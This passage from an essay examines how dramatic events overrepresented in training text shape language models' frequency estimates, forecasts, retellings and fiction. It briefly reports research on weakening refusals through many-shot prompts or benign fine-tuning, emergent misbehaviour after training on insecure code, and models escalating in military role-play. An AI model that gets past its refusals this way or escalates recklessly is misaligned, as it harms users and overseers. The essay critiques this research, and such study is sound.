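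Later work used patterns like Gordon and Schubert's to train neural networks. *Temporal Common Sense Acquisition with Minimal Supervision* (2020) trained a model on clues in unlabelled text about how long events last, how often they happen and at what time of day. The model handled reporting bias better than Google's language model BERT. A survey, *An Overview Of Temporal Commonsense Reasoning and Acquisition* (2023), found that the model also predicted durations and frequencies much better than standard BERT.

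A large language model has a reason to learn some of this even without special patterns. To predict the last word of "I hadn't slept in", it helps to know that "days" is a plausible complaint and "minutes" is not. Training rewards the model for matching q over words, and some of those words are easier to predict if it represents p.

### Different kinds of text

The formula so far treats the corpus as one pile of reports. A language model never has to predict the average of that pile. It predicts what comes next after a particular opening, so each kind of text can have its own selection factors. If c is the kind of text, then

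q(e | c) = p(e)s(e | c) / Σ p(e′)s(e′ | c)

where the vertical bar means "given". In an official table of deaths, s is 1 for every cause, because the table includes each death once. In thrillers, s for homicide is enormous. A model that can tell a table from a thriller learns both sets of proportions and uses whichever fits the opening.

Suppose that of 1,000 documents about causes of death, 999 are newspaper articles in which homicide accounts for 40% of the deaths mentioned, and one is a statistical report in which it accounts for 1%. A learner that only counted mentions would estimate homicide's share at 39.96%. A language model trained on the same documents would predict about 40% after a headline and about 1% after the heading of a statistical table. An assistant asked what share of Americans die by homicide can use the second estimate, particularly if its post-training has taught it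 to answer factual questions in the style of a reference book.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found some evidence that models can also learn which kinds of text are reliable and learn more from them. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), they gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about the aliases, along with statements about who each alias was. Statements marked with one random string of letters always agreed with the answers, while those marked with another never did. The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, with the same two marks but no questions. The model's answers about the new aliases reflected the statements with the reliable mark more than those with the other mark.

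The effect was small. It appeared only in models with about a billion parameters or more, and it grew with model size. In one version of the test, the model learned statements with a completely new mark even better than those with the trustworthy one, which the researchers couldn't explain. Web text is also much messier than random marks that are always right or always wrong. Still, the experiment supports the idea that a model can learn to treat a novel differently from an encyclopedia. Larger models do seem to separate fact from well-known fiction. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model gave real things an average probability of 0.994 of being real, compared with 0.002 for things from known fiction.

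A model that has learned which sources to trust can still get a distorted picture from news. Murder reports in the New York Times are nearly always true, so a model that rates sources by accuracy would reasonably accept them all. It could still be unable to estimate how many people died of heart disease on the same day. To correct for that, it needs to have learned how newspapers choose stories or what the official figures are.

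A model can estimate how often something happens more easily from published figures, but only where they exist. For family quarrels, it has to rely on surveys that asked something similar, clues like those Gordon and Schubert used, or the stories. We therefore expect its estimates to be best for deaths and crashes, where the public record is good, and worse for the events of an ordinary week.

### Which uses bring out the tilt

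A model may have learned both the newspaper's proportions and the official ones, and which it uses depends partly on what it is asked to do. In *Express Your Doubts* (2025), Wagner and Abend distinguish three requests, using the example of a coin that lands heads more often than tails. A model continuing a text about a coin toss should say heads as often as such texts do, which may be more often than the coin lands heads. A model guessing the outcome of one toss should always say heads, since that guess is most likely to be right. Its answer should match the coin's actual probability only when it is asked for that probability.

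The same applies to causes of death. A base model continuing "Police were called to a house on Tuesday after" should produce a crime, because its continuation should reflect what newspapers choose to report. A model asked to guess what killed one unnamed American should answer heart disease every time, which is the most common cause but leaves out all the others. A model asked for the share of deaths from each cause should match the death records, with 29% for heart disease and about 1% for homicide if it counts only the fifteen causes. The probability that a model gives to the word "murdered" is a poor estimate of a person's risk of murder because it reflects newspapers' selection rather than the death records.

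Wagner and Abend recommend having the model state probabilities in its answer, because making the model better informed can improve those probabilities. They admit that current models often state poor ones. The skew in a model's continuations of text is harder to remove, because developers would have to change the data or the training objective.

A model is more likely to overrepresent drama when it invents examples. Someone may ask for a thousand fictional patients to train another program, or for a "typical" family, without specifying proportions. The model then has to choose a kind of text to imitate, and stories about patients and families are selected for drama. The same problem can arise when social scientists have a model answer a survey as a 60-year-old woman from Ohio, then as other people, and combine the answers. If the survey asks what has happened to her in the past year, the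 answer may reflect fiction more than the lives of women in Ohio.

Post-training also makes assistants worse at producing varied output. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. Told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. On 100 questions from American opinion surveys, the distribution of simulated respondents' answers was 0.46 away from the real one, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. When the researchers asked the model to state the distribution instead, the distance was 0.22. Base models also sampled badly, but in three families of small open models the post-trained versions were worse on average.

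Newer work suggests that the problem is not specific to GPT-4o. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, report that better prompts and changes to how a model picks its words only partly reduce the mismatch, and they propose training that rewards a model for producing outcomes it has produced too rarely. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models described the distribution of human answers more accurately than they simulated it, while models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to do the opposite.

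This collapse could make drama either rarer or more common in a model's output. A model asked a thousand times to invent an American who died last year may give heart disease nearly every time, which would leave out strokes and kidney failure as well as murders. If the request says "character" instead of "American", the model may give murder nearly every time. The selection formula predicts the mix in a base model's text, but not which answer a post-trained model will repeat.

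A developer who needs realistic examples can avoid both problems by having a program pick the cause of death at random, in the official proportions, before the model writes about a patient who died of it. This gets the number of murders right, but the model may still make individual deaths too dramatic, for example by having a patient with heart disease collapse in front of a crowd.

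## Tests of language models for a tilt towards dramatic events

A model can predict newspaper text perfectly and still give the official death figures, so its corpus alone does not show what estimates it will give. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) counted mentions of murders and breaths in text, and Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested three models directly in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* BERT and RoBERTa fill gaps in sentences, and GPT-2 continues them. All three were leading models in 2019 and are very small by today's standards.

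Shwartz and Choi listed things that people do or undergo, from blinking to being murdered, and used American statistics to estimate how often each happens in a lifetime. They compared these estimates with the Google word counts that Gordon and Van Durme had used, and with the probabilities that the models gave to each verb after openings such as "The person is".

Their measure of mismatch, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of proportions agree and grows as they move apart. The plain word counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77 each, so all three models were further from reality than the word counts. The models did better than the counts on some common actions that people seldom write about, such as eating and blinking, but worse on breathing and thinking. They also overestimated rare events such as dying, which had a larger share in the models than in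 life or in the word counts.

In the individual predictions, the tilt was towards good events as well as bad ones. BERT's most likely verbs after "The person" were "wins" and "died", at 11.4% each. After "The person is", it gave "killed" 7.5% and "married" 6.6%. GPT-2's top predictions were undramatic words such as "let", "see" and "make".

Shwartz and Choi's comparison doesn't quite show that models amplify the bias in their training corpus, as they concluded. Their word counts came from web text of around 2006, while BERT learned partly from Wikipedia, which has many biographies of dead people. A model can overestimate the frequency of dying relative to the 2006 web and still match its own corpus exactly. The wording of the test may also have affected the results, since people rarely write "the person is" about someone they know, and the phrase is more typical of police reports than of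 personal letters. In Wagner and Abend's terms, Shwartz and Choi asked the models to continue a text, not to estimate a frequency, and they acknowledged that the models' scores are not frequencies.

In one test, language models continued short scenes. When a man turned on a tap, one model had the water run in a steady stream, while a small version of GPT-2 had a fire break out. The largest GPT-2 had the man's blood spray everywhere, but with a different method of picking words, the same model had the bath fill up. A man with a parking ticket paid it in some continuations and went to jail or into police custody in others.

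A multiple-choice test measured the same ability more strictly. In one question, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the model has to choose whether she loses her appetite or pours milk into the bowl. The best model chose correctly 61% of the time, against 55% for a baseline that always gave the same answer. Shwartz and Choi then added phrases that signal a defied expectation, such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite". Gordon and Schubert had used phrases of this kind to estimate how often people sleep. Adding them mostly lowered the scores, because the models kept the usual association even when the sentence denied it, for example by linking onions with watering eyes.

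Nobody appears to have published the same test on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work is on images, where Kamath and colleagues found that larger models and more data did little to help models learn what captions leave out. They treated colours as an exception, for a reason that may apply to text too. People write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana", but models still learn that bananas are yellow, because yellow looks much the same on everything and colour words are common. "Black" alone appears in 3.2% of the captions in their web collection. Scenes described as "before a game" and "before an exam" share no visual feature, and only about 0.2% of captions help with time order. If language models learn in a similar way, they could work out that people breathe constantly from facts scattered through medical and sports writing, but it would be harder to work out how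 many evenings in an average month are pleasant.

### Asking for the figures

*Judged frequency of lethal events* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1978) reported experiments in which people consistently overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. People also exaggerated particular causes compared with others that kill equally often. The researchers suggested several possible sources of these errors, including disproportionate exposure and how memorable a kind of death is.

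A researcher could put the same questions to a language model and check its answers against the death records. No published study appears to have done this with current models, or to have run a similar test for crimes or natural disasters. This is surprising, since the work would probably take only a week.

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, came closest to testing for this tilt. They compared models' answers with ten sets of American statistics on subjects including income, diabetes, drug use and arrests, and found that the models did poorly overall. The arrest data come from the FBI, but the questions concern the race and sex of the people arrested, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still overestimate the crime rate tenfold.

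The method also makes the poor scores hard to interpret. One question asks whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. The researchers read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from models that make them available. For closed models, they asked the question many times and counted the answers. A model that always gave the more likely answer, "no", would appear to put the rate of use at zero. Asking for the percentage would avoid this problem, and post-trained models tend to be better at stating proportions than at giving answers that match them.

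Some of the errors are probably unrelated to reporting bias. In one of Plečko and colleagues' examples, a 45-year-old woman who is tired, doesn't smoke and has a body mass index of 29 asks how likely she is to have diabetes. A model may have learned the national rate but not the rate for people like her, because each added characteristic divides people into smaller groups, with less text about each.

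Other benchmarks measure something other than a tilt towards danger, despite their names. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), models rated moral and health risks as far more worrying than people did. They also gave extremely high worry ratings to recreational risks such as extreme sports. But their answers about whether they would take such risks often showed less concern than people's answers. A high rating could come from treating accidents as common or as terrible. It could also come from post-training that rewards cautious language, which the gap between the ratings and the choices makes plausible.

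*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test for availability bias, the tendency to judge an event likely if examples come easily to mind. The model estimates the chance of some outcome with and without a recent example of it in the prompt. The difference between the two answers measures the effect of one mention in the prompt, but not the effect of several million mentions in the training data, which would influence both answers.

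There is better evidence that current models find negativity where people don't. In *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), trained annotators and six frontier models marked passages in 50 English news articles that could exploit a reader's mental shortcuts. On average, the models marked passages as exploiting negativity bias in 39 articles, compared with 23 in the agreed human annotations. They also marked passages as painting the past as better than the present in 10.5 articles, compared with 6. Most of the passages the models marked contained obvious surface signs, such as gloomy words, without the manipulation.

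The human labels are uncertain, since one annotator marked negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11 before a third person settled the differences. But the models marked far more than 24. This makes it risky to measure how much of the news is negative with a model that was not trained for the task. Talaga and colleagues reduced that risk by training their model on hand-labelled posts. However, a model that marks too many passages as negative may still estimate accurately how often bad events happen.

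### Predicting war

A test of conflict forecasts comes closer to comparing news coverage with a model's beliefs. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) divides the number of English-language news articles about conflict in each of 22 countries by the number of recorded conflict events there. This gives a selection factor measured in articles per event, which ranged from 0.29 for Myanmar to 63.9 for Israel. Ukraine had the most articles, 1.1 million, but only about four per event because it also had the most events.

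Nemkova asked GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, both from 2024, whether deaths from armed conflict in a given country would rise to more than 130% of their recent level over a given 30 days. The prompts gave only the country's name and the dates. If heavy coverage made models more likely to predict violence, they should have predicted such rises most often for the most heavily covered countries.

Llama predicted a rise in all 210 cases from the seven least covered countries, which include South Sudan, Yemen and Myanmar, and was right in 53 of them. GPT-4o predicted no rise in any of the 120 cases from the four most covered countries, so it missed all five that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

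Two of the four countries were Belarus and Poland, which have almost no armed conflict and which Nemkova included partly as a check. GPT-4o answered "no" every time, which was right in 115 of 120 cases. Llama's answer of "yes" every time is better evidence of a tilt towards conflict. One possible explanation is that a model learns about a country from everything written about it, and that most English-language writing on South Sudan concerns war, while writing on Poland also covers football, elections and holidays. A model could then form a more violent picture of a country from fewer articles. Nemkova didn't measure what share of the text about each country concerned conflict, so this explanation is a guess.

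As a comparison, Nemkova trained a simple statistical model on eleven facts about the preceding month, such as the number of deaths and whether they were rising, without telling it the country. It scored 0.40 on F1, which combines the share of rises a forecaster catches with the share of its predicted rises that are correct. Llama scored 0.37 and GPT-4o 0.33, which is what a program that always answered "yes" would get. The comparison was uneven because the language models had no figures for the recent past. When Nemkova gave them the number of conflict events in each of the previous three months, Llama's score fell to 0.25 and GPT-4o's to 0.17, though they still lacked the death counts that the statistical model used.

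She concludes that the models sort countries into categories and do not forecast. The test supports this for two models that are now old, each run once per case. It does not show a general expectation of catastrophe, because GPT-4o erred towards calm while Llama erred towards war.

### Playing governments

Other researchers have had models choose a government's actions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models play the leaders of invented countries, and the models tended to escalate. In 2026, Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, published simulations of nuclear crises in which models released in 2025 also escalated.

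Rivera and colleagues suggested that this might be because the literature on international relations covers how conflicts escalate more than how they calm down. This is consistent with how news and fiction are selected, since scholars also have little to write about when a border is peaceful.

The design of a crisis game, rather than a tilt in the training data, could explain why a model escalates. The game starts in a crisis and usually gives the model an opponent and a list of moves, some of them violent. A player choosing at random from such a list would escalate fairly often. The prompt may also define success as winning, or set a deadline after which the other side gains the advantage. A human player given the same instructions might also escalate.

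The model could also be responding to the exercise as if it were a story. A prompt about a president facing an ultimatum resembles the opening of a thriller, and thrillers rarely settle a standoff peacefully in the early chapters. The training text would still be the cause, but through a genre that the prompt evoked rather than through what the model learned about real governments. The remedy would differ too. If the trouble came from spy novels, removing half the scholarship on escalation wouldn't help, but making the prompt read less like a spy novel might.

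Nemkova's forecasts are some evidence against the simplest version of the literature explanation. GPT-4o and Llama presumably learned from much the same public writing about war, yet when they gave the same answer for every country in a group, one predicted calm and the other violence. Differences in post-training, or in how each model handles uncertainty, must account for part of that. But forecasting a war is a separate task from choosing one, and a model could forecast wars well and still choose them recklessly.

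Two kinds of experiment would separate the explanations. One would test the same model in games with calm openings, neutral descriptions in place of presidents and ultimatums, and equal numbers of peaceful and violent moves. The other would use a single game to compare models that differ only in how much writing about escalation they were pretrained on. If models escalated even in calm games, and escalated more when pretrained on more of this writing, the writing would be a plausible cause.

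### What survives retelling

Retelling tests show what a model keeps from a story, whereas the tests above look at what it adds to a question or a scene. Since the 1930s, psychologists have used a version of the children's game of telephone, in which one person reads a story and writes it down from memory, the next person does the same with that version, and so on. Whatever people find memorable or worth passing on survives longest.

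The main evidence that a language model selects for drama as people do is *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023), by Joseph Stubbersfield and Alberto Acerbi, whose work on murder in novels came up earlier. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), by Perez, Kovač and colleagues, reports that the model in that study favoured negative over positive information. It also showed human-like biases for social content (who did what with whom, as in gossip), threats, gender stereotypes and information about biology. Retelling is a second round of selection, so a model that drops the pleasant parts of a news report would make an already gloomy source gloomier.

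Perez and colleagues' own experiments measured other properties. They put 20 human texts through chains of 50 retellings, using six models and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran each chain five times and scored every version for length, difficulty, toxicity and positivity.

Perez and colleagues then calculated where each chain was heading. Suppose that, for one model and one instruction, the positivity of a text after 50 retellings is 0.3 plus 0.4 times its starting value, on a scale from −1 to 1. A sad text that starts at −0.5 will reach 0.1 after 50 retellings and 0.34 after 100. With more retellings it will approach 0.5, and so will a cheerful text that starts at 0.9. They call 0.5 the attractor. Its strength is one minus the multiplier, which is 0.6 in this example. A strong attractor brings texts to similar levels of positivity,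 whatever their starting values.

Toxicity fell quickly to nearly zero for all the models. Positivity largely kept its original spread when models rephrased texts, but looser instructions moved texts towards a more positive attractor and produced stronger attractors overall. In the two model families where the researchers compared base and post-trained versions, post-training made little clear difference to final toxicity and positivity. The researchers suggest that cleaning the training data may already have had the effect expected of post-training.

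Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran longer chains with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. In each chain, they told 100 copies of the model in turn to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent, and they ran 100 chains for each text. A 195-word news article about the renovation of three public libraries shrank to about 50 words. The name of the city always stayed in, but the quotations, the hedges and a councilman's worries about the cost mostly disappeared, usually within the first few steps.

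Disagreement also faded. A text that described three views of data collection, each attributed to people who held it, ended with fewer than one of the three on average. The remaining text tended to read like a framework for thinking about the issue, often with numbered points. If there were a strong tilt towards conflict, disagreement between people should have lasted longest.

The results for emotion were more mixed. Five posts announced the same change of job in increasingly excited language. The most excited post, which was all capitals and crying, fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point intensity scale. The next most excited fell from 5.05 to 1.50 and ended up below a post that had started out only mildly emotional. Ghafouri and Ferrara then wrote five more posts about the same move, each expressing a single emotion, and had a language model classify the results. After the 100th retelling,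 they asked for one more version, this time for a human reader.

| Emotion in the original post | Still the main emotion after 100 retellings | After one more version, written for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anger and anxiety persisted in posts that models retold to one another 100 times, which fits the human preference for threatening information. A single instruction to write for a person then changed the emotion in most of the anxious posts and over a third of the angry ones, usually to hope. Joyful posts did not shift in this way. The results rest on one invented post per emotion, all about changing jobs, so they don't show that models always keep anger or always lose disgust. The sudden change in the last step is harder to dismiss, because the model and the material stayed the same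 and only the audience changed.

Another of their experiments gave models competing arguments about whether a university should host a controversial speaker, including the risk of violent clashes on campus and the effect on the university's reputation. When models passed on each argument separately, about 28% of the ideas in the argument about violence survived, compared with 38% for reputation. When they passed on all the arguments in one text, the argument about violence kept 29% of its ideas and the one about reputation kept 15%. The argument from free speech, which involves no danger, kept 27%. The threat of violence therefore did well when arguments competed for space, but so did free speech, which people also find persuasive.

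The later chains do not refute Acerbi and Stubbersfield's finding, although their results seem to conflict with it. Perez and colleagues measured toxicity with a program that detects rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language, and a courteous account of a massacre would score close to zero. Their positivity score is based on the emotional value of words, so a disaster can score as cheerful, as in the earlier sunlit ferry example. A model could keep every death in a story and still improve both scores. Ghafouri and Ferrara come closer to measuring content, but they asked for the "important parts", which encourages a model to cut feeling and keep facts.

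The models, lengths and instructions also differ. A fair comparison would pass Acerbi and Stubbersfield's stories through current models under all these instructions and count which events survive, rather than judge how the sentences sound. A second test should run the chains on a text that combines a quiet story with a dramatic one, such as a couple repainting their kitchen while a neighbour's house burns down. If the retellings drop the kitchen and keep the fire, the model has selected for drama, even if it describes the fire calmly.

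### An argument in search of an experiment

In *The Storyteller in the Model*, Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) argue that language models learn the conventions of storytelling from human writing, including heroes, villains, underdogs, rising tension and the twist that resolves it, and that these conventions then appear outside fiction, especially in long conversations. A model helping someone with a dispute at work might gradually treat it as a drama, cast the user as the underdog, and steer towards a showdown the user never wanted.

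The argument is plausible and worth testing, but Rigby and colleagues did not test it. They reviewed other people's studies, and they acknowledge that none was designed to isolate this mechanism in long conversations. In their abstract, they more boldly describe the evidence as consistent with a "statistically traceable and practically significant influence" on behaviour that intensifies as conversations lengthen.

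Several of the studies support a more general claim than a tilt towards dramatic events. Anil and colleagues showed in 2024 that a long prompt full of examples of forbidden behaviour can weaken a model's refusals, and that the effect grows with the number of examples. This shows that models copy patterns in a long conversation, but not that they drift towards stories when the conversation contains none. Chen and colleagues found directions inside models that correspond to traits such as deceptiveness, but nobody has shown that stories caused them.

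Rigby and colleagues cite a study that arguably counts against them. In that study, He and colleagues (2024) found that training a safe model on as few as 100 carefully chosen harmless examples could raise the success rate of attacks on it from below 20% to above 70%. Rigby and colleagues take this as evidence that the structure of text shapes behaviour in ways that are not apparent from its content, which seems right. But the most damaging examples were often lists, bullet points or maths questions, which are very unlike stories.

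Yi and colleagues (2026) found that models are bad at playing villains. They had models act characters ranging from saintly to wicked, and the wicked ones came out as merely aggressive or gave obvious moral lectures. They attribute this mostly to safety training. Rigby and colleagues suggest instead that kindly characters dominate human writing, so the models learned to prefer them. That explanation fits poorly with their main claim, since a corpus with enough conflict to push conversations towards it should also contain convincing villains.

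Rigby and colleagues deal with the objections more fairly than their abstract suggests. One objection is that post-training changes much of a model's behaviour, so a drift that appears in a finished assistant may have come from there. Another is that models also learn from textbooks and computer code, and their skill at mathematics owes little to stories about heroes. Rigby and colleagues name results that would prove them wrong, such as finding that signs of heroes, villains and underdogs do not become more frequent as conversations lengthen. They also outline a study to test this, which would compare conversations of up to 5 turns, 6 to 15 turns and more than 15, record what each user wanted at the start, and check at the end whether the conversation had moved away from it.

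Until someone runs that study, their proposals for monitoring deployed systems are premature. These include an index of how saturated a conversation is with narrative and a threshold at which a human would step in. Without a measured effect, nobody knows where the threshold should be or whether crossing it does any harm.

### Changing the training text

Changing a corpus is the strongest way to find out how it affects a model. Shwartz and Choi did this on a small scale with colours, giving BERT and RoBERTa sentences from Wikipedia with the colour words hidden. The larger BERT predicted the right colour 56% of the time, and 70% after extra training on over a million such sentences. The extra training improved the models' answers but also introduced new oddities, because people are more likely to mention a cat's colour when it is unusual, such as blue.

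Rigby and colleagues also cite experiments by Betley and colleagues that measured behavior. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, writing computer code with hidden security flaws, made it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. This gives some support to the worry about stories, because it means that what a model learns from thrillers could affect its behavior elsewhere. But the training examples showed an assistant harming its user, which detective novels do not.

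*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which researchers varied the amount of writing about badly behaved and well-behaved AI systems in the pretraining corpus. Models trained on more writing about misbehaving AI misbehaved more in tests, while more writing about well-behaved AI reduced misbehavior. Post-training weakened these differences without removing them. The results show that the balance of good and bad conduct in a corpus can affect how a finished model behaves.

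The experiment changed only the writing about AI, so it doesn't show that a corpus full of murders makes a model more violent or more fond of danger. An assistant is an AI and describes itself as one, so a text about what AI systems do in effect describes the character the assistant will play, while a novel about a jealous husband describes somebody else. The effect might extend to human characters, perhaps more weakly, or it might depend entirely on the label "AI", and the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

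To test the wider worry, developers could pretrain several small models on corpora of the same size, adding crime reports and thrillers to one corpus and an equal amount of diaries and accounts of ordinary days to another. They could then ask the models to estimate how common murders and house fires are, write stories, and choose between a secure, ordinary life and a risky, eventful one. Rigby and colleagues propose a similar comparison for fine-tuning, between stories built on classic plots and neutral text of the same length. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models to choose a blend of web pages, so training several for this test is feasible.

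## How post-training changes the drama in models' stories

When Shwartz and Choi gave GPT-2, a base model from 2019, a scene in which a man turned on a tap, the model could continue it with a fire. Readers of chatbots' fiction tend to complain of the opposite, that the stories are tidy and little is at stake. If they are right, something in training removes too much drama, because the corpus itself contains many murders.

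### One plot for 236 countries

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 11,800 stories in January 2025, 50 for each of 236 countries. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with the nationality changed for each country. They included "potential" because the model had often summarised existing novels in earlier tests without it.

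In the usual American story, a woman returns to her small home town after stressful years in a big city. An old friend or neighbour tells her that the town is in trouble, perhaps because a developer wants to knock down the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she decides to stay. Of the 50 American stories, 23 had titles beginning "The Last Train". In the Norwegian stories, the heroine typically meets a forest spirit who warns her that the village and nature are out of balance. Of these 50 stories, 20 were titled "The Whispering Pines".

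Romance was almost absent, and conflicts were small and ended in reconciliation. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force a village into a refugee camp, and the villagers respond with murals and vigils until a peace agreement lets them go home. War was mostly in the background of gpt-4o-mini's Israeli stories, despite heavy news coverage of conflict in Israel. In some, the opponent is a developer who wants to build a resort on an olive grove.

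The stories came from one small model and one prompt, and the prompt may explain much of the result. A request for a "Norwegian story" invites heritage and folklore, and a request for a love story would presumably have produced one. Rettberg and Wigers raise this doubt too. Of the 11,800 stories, they read those from four countries closely and sampled many others, and found that the same material kept recurring after about ten stories from a country. Their software counted words rather than plots. The research was still awaiting peer review when they published it. It did not compare the stories with human stories written to the same prompt or with a base model's stories, so it cannot show that post-training made them so mild.

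### The same stories before and after post-training

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off human short stories after 40, 60, 80 or 90% of the sentences, had models write the rest, and compared the results with the original endings. *The New Yorker* published 3,023 of the stories between 1945 and 2019. Another 230 came from Tell Me a Story, a collection that 28 recruited writers produced from set prompts in workshops, and 100 came from StoryStar, a free self-publishing site.

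The main models were four versions of Olmo, an openly documented model, with 32 billion parameters. The first was the base model, and the second had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples of good answers. The third had also learned from pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. The fourth, the finished model, was then trained with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. All four share the same pretraining, so any difference between them comes from post-training or the prompt. The base model received only the unfinished story, while the others were also told to continue it in the same tone and style.

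A program then sorted every sentence by its main emotion. Li and colleagues call anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust "conflict", and add these to surprise, curiosity, confusion and realisation to get a story's emotional charge. This is narrower than narrative conflict, since a scene in which a woman poisons her husband would add nothing to the score if its sentences were emotionally neutral.

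To measure how a story moves between subjects, the researchers turned each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning and calculated the distance from each sentence to the next. They then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their average. Distances of 1, 1 and 1 give 0, while distances of 0.8, 1 and 1.2 give 0.2. A story that stays in one kitchen for a page and then skips ten years scores higher than one that moves on by the same amount in every sentence.

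The table gives the results for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Measure | Authors | Base model | After imitating examples | After learning from preferences | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger and related emotions | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Fear and anxiety | 8.0% | 2.1% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
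| Warmth and affection | 6.4% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Unevenness of theme | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |

The base model wrote more angry sentences than human writers did, and the finished model wrote fewer. Li and colleagues say the finished model ended up further from the human level than the base model had been, in the opposite direction. Their figures support this only for neutral sentences, and barely. For anger, the base model was 27 points above the human level and the finished model was 12 points below it.

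The finished model's stories contain slightly more fear and sadness than the *New Yorker* authors' endings, but they lack characters who are angry, disgusted, puzzled or surprised. Their style also narrowed, varying about half as much from one story to the next as the authors' did.

The base model's excess of anger is less certain than it looks, because it appeared only with the *New Yorker* stories. The base model wrote 12.2% angry sentences for Tell Me a Story, against 11.2% for human writers, and 9.7% for StoryStar, against 9.9%. Its surprise and curiosity were about double the human level in both. Li and colleagues suggest that emotionally charged genres are overrepresented in web data, but that should raise anger in all three collections. The base model's *New Yorker* continuations also averaged about 41 words per sentence, against 16 for the human writers, and the team had set all the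 models to pick unlikely words fairly often. Some of that text may have been rambling that the emotion program couldn't sort properly. Even on human prose, the program put only about two-thirds of test sentences in the right group.

The finding that the finished model writes less anger than people do is more robust. Its endings had about half as many angry sentences as the human endings in both of the smaller collections, and well under half in *The New Yorker*. The model also wrote much the same way whatever it was continuing. The emotional charge of its endings differed by 3.3 percentage points between the most and least charged collections, compared with 17.8 points for the human endings.

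One example Li and colleagues use to illustrate the pattern, taken from Tell Me a Story, is about a painter who wakes up after a painted room seemed to cross into ordinary life. In the author's version, he smells bacon and works out that Paul must be making breakfast. The base model opened with "Something was terribly wrong." The post-trained model had him sit up with creaking joints and feel refreshed. The author's version starts most quietly, but over the whole continuation 49.4% of its sentences were emotionally charged, compared with 41.7% of the base model's and 17.0% of the post-trained model's. Li and colleagues don't offer the example as evidence, and in this case the base model falls below the author, not above.

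They repeated the test on three other families of open models, comparing only the base and finished versions. This table shows emotional charge. The figures vary a little because each comparison used the stories available for that model.

| Model | *New Yorker*: authors | Base | Finished | Tell Me a Story: authors | Base | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 32 billion parameters | 41.0% | 79.2% | 20.7% | 26.5% | 44.9% | 19.5% |
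| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 41.0% | 67.6% | 38.9% | 25.4% | 43.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 37.2% | 68.4% | 35.3% | 25.4% | 58.4% | 55.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 33.1% | 55.1% | 32.8% | 25.4% | 48.0% | 27.9% |

Post-training made the models' stories less charged in every case, though the change was tiny for Llama on the workshop stories. Only Olmo ended clearly below the human level. Qwen and Gemma ended close to it or a little above, and Llama's workshop stories remained more than twice as charged as the originals. On this evidence, post-training generally makes fiction calmer, but only some models end up writing calmer fiction than people do.

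### Guessing how a story ends

Counting angry sentences does not show whether a story keeps its reader guessing. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, set out to measure narrative tension with a method they call 100-Endings:

1. Start about a tenth of the way into a story, and stop after each sentence from there on.
2. Give a language model the text so far and have it write 100 separate guesses at how the story ends.
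3. Have a second model compare each guess with the rest of the real story and decide whether the events match. A vague likeness of theme does not count.
4. Record the share of guesses that fail. If 85 of the 100 are wrong, the score at that sentence is 0.85.
5. Average the scores over the whole story.

John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village" shows that this method can pick up plenty of tension in a story even when nobody has quarrelled. Richard, a married man, walks Rebecca home and stands with her in her tiny flat, looking at the snow. After 91% of the story, 45 of the 100 guesses were still wrong. Some had him pull her towards him, while the judge accepted one in which he only touches the curtain.

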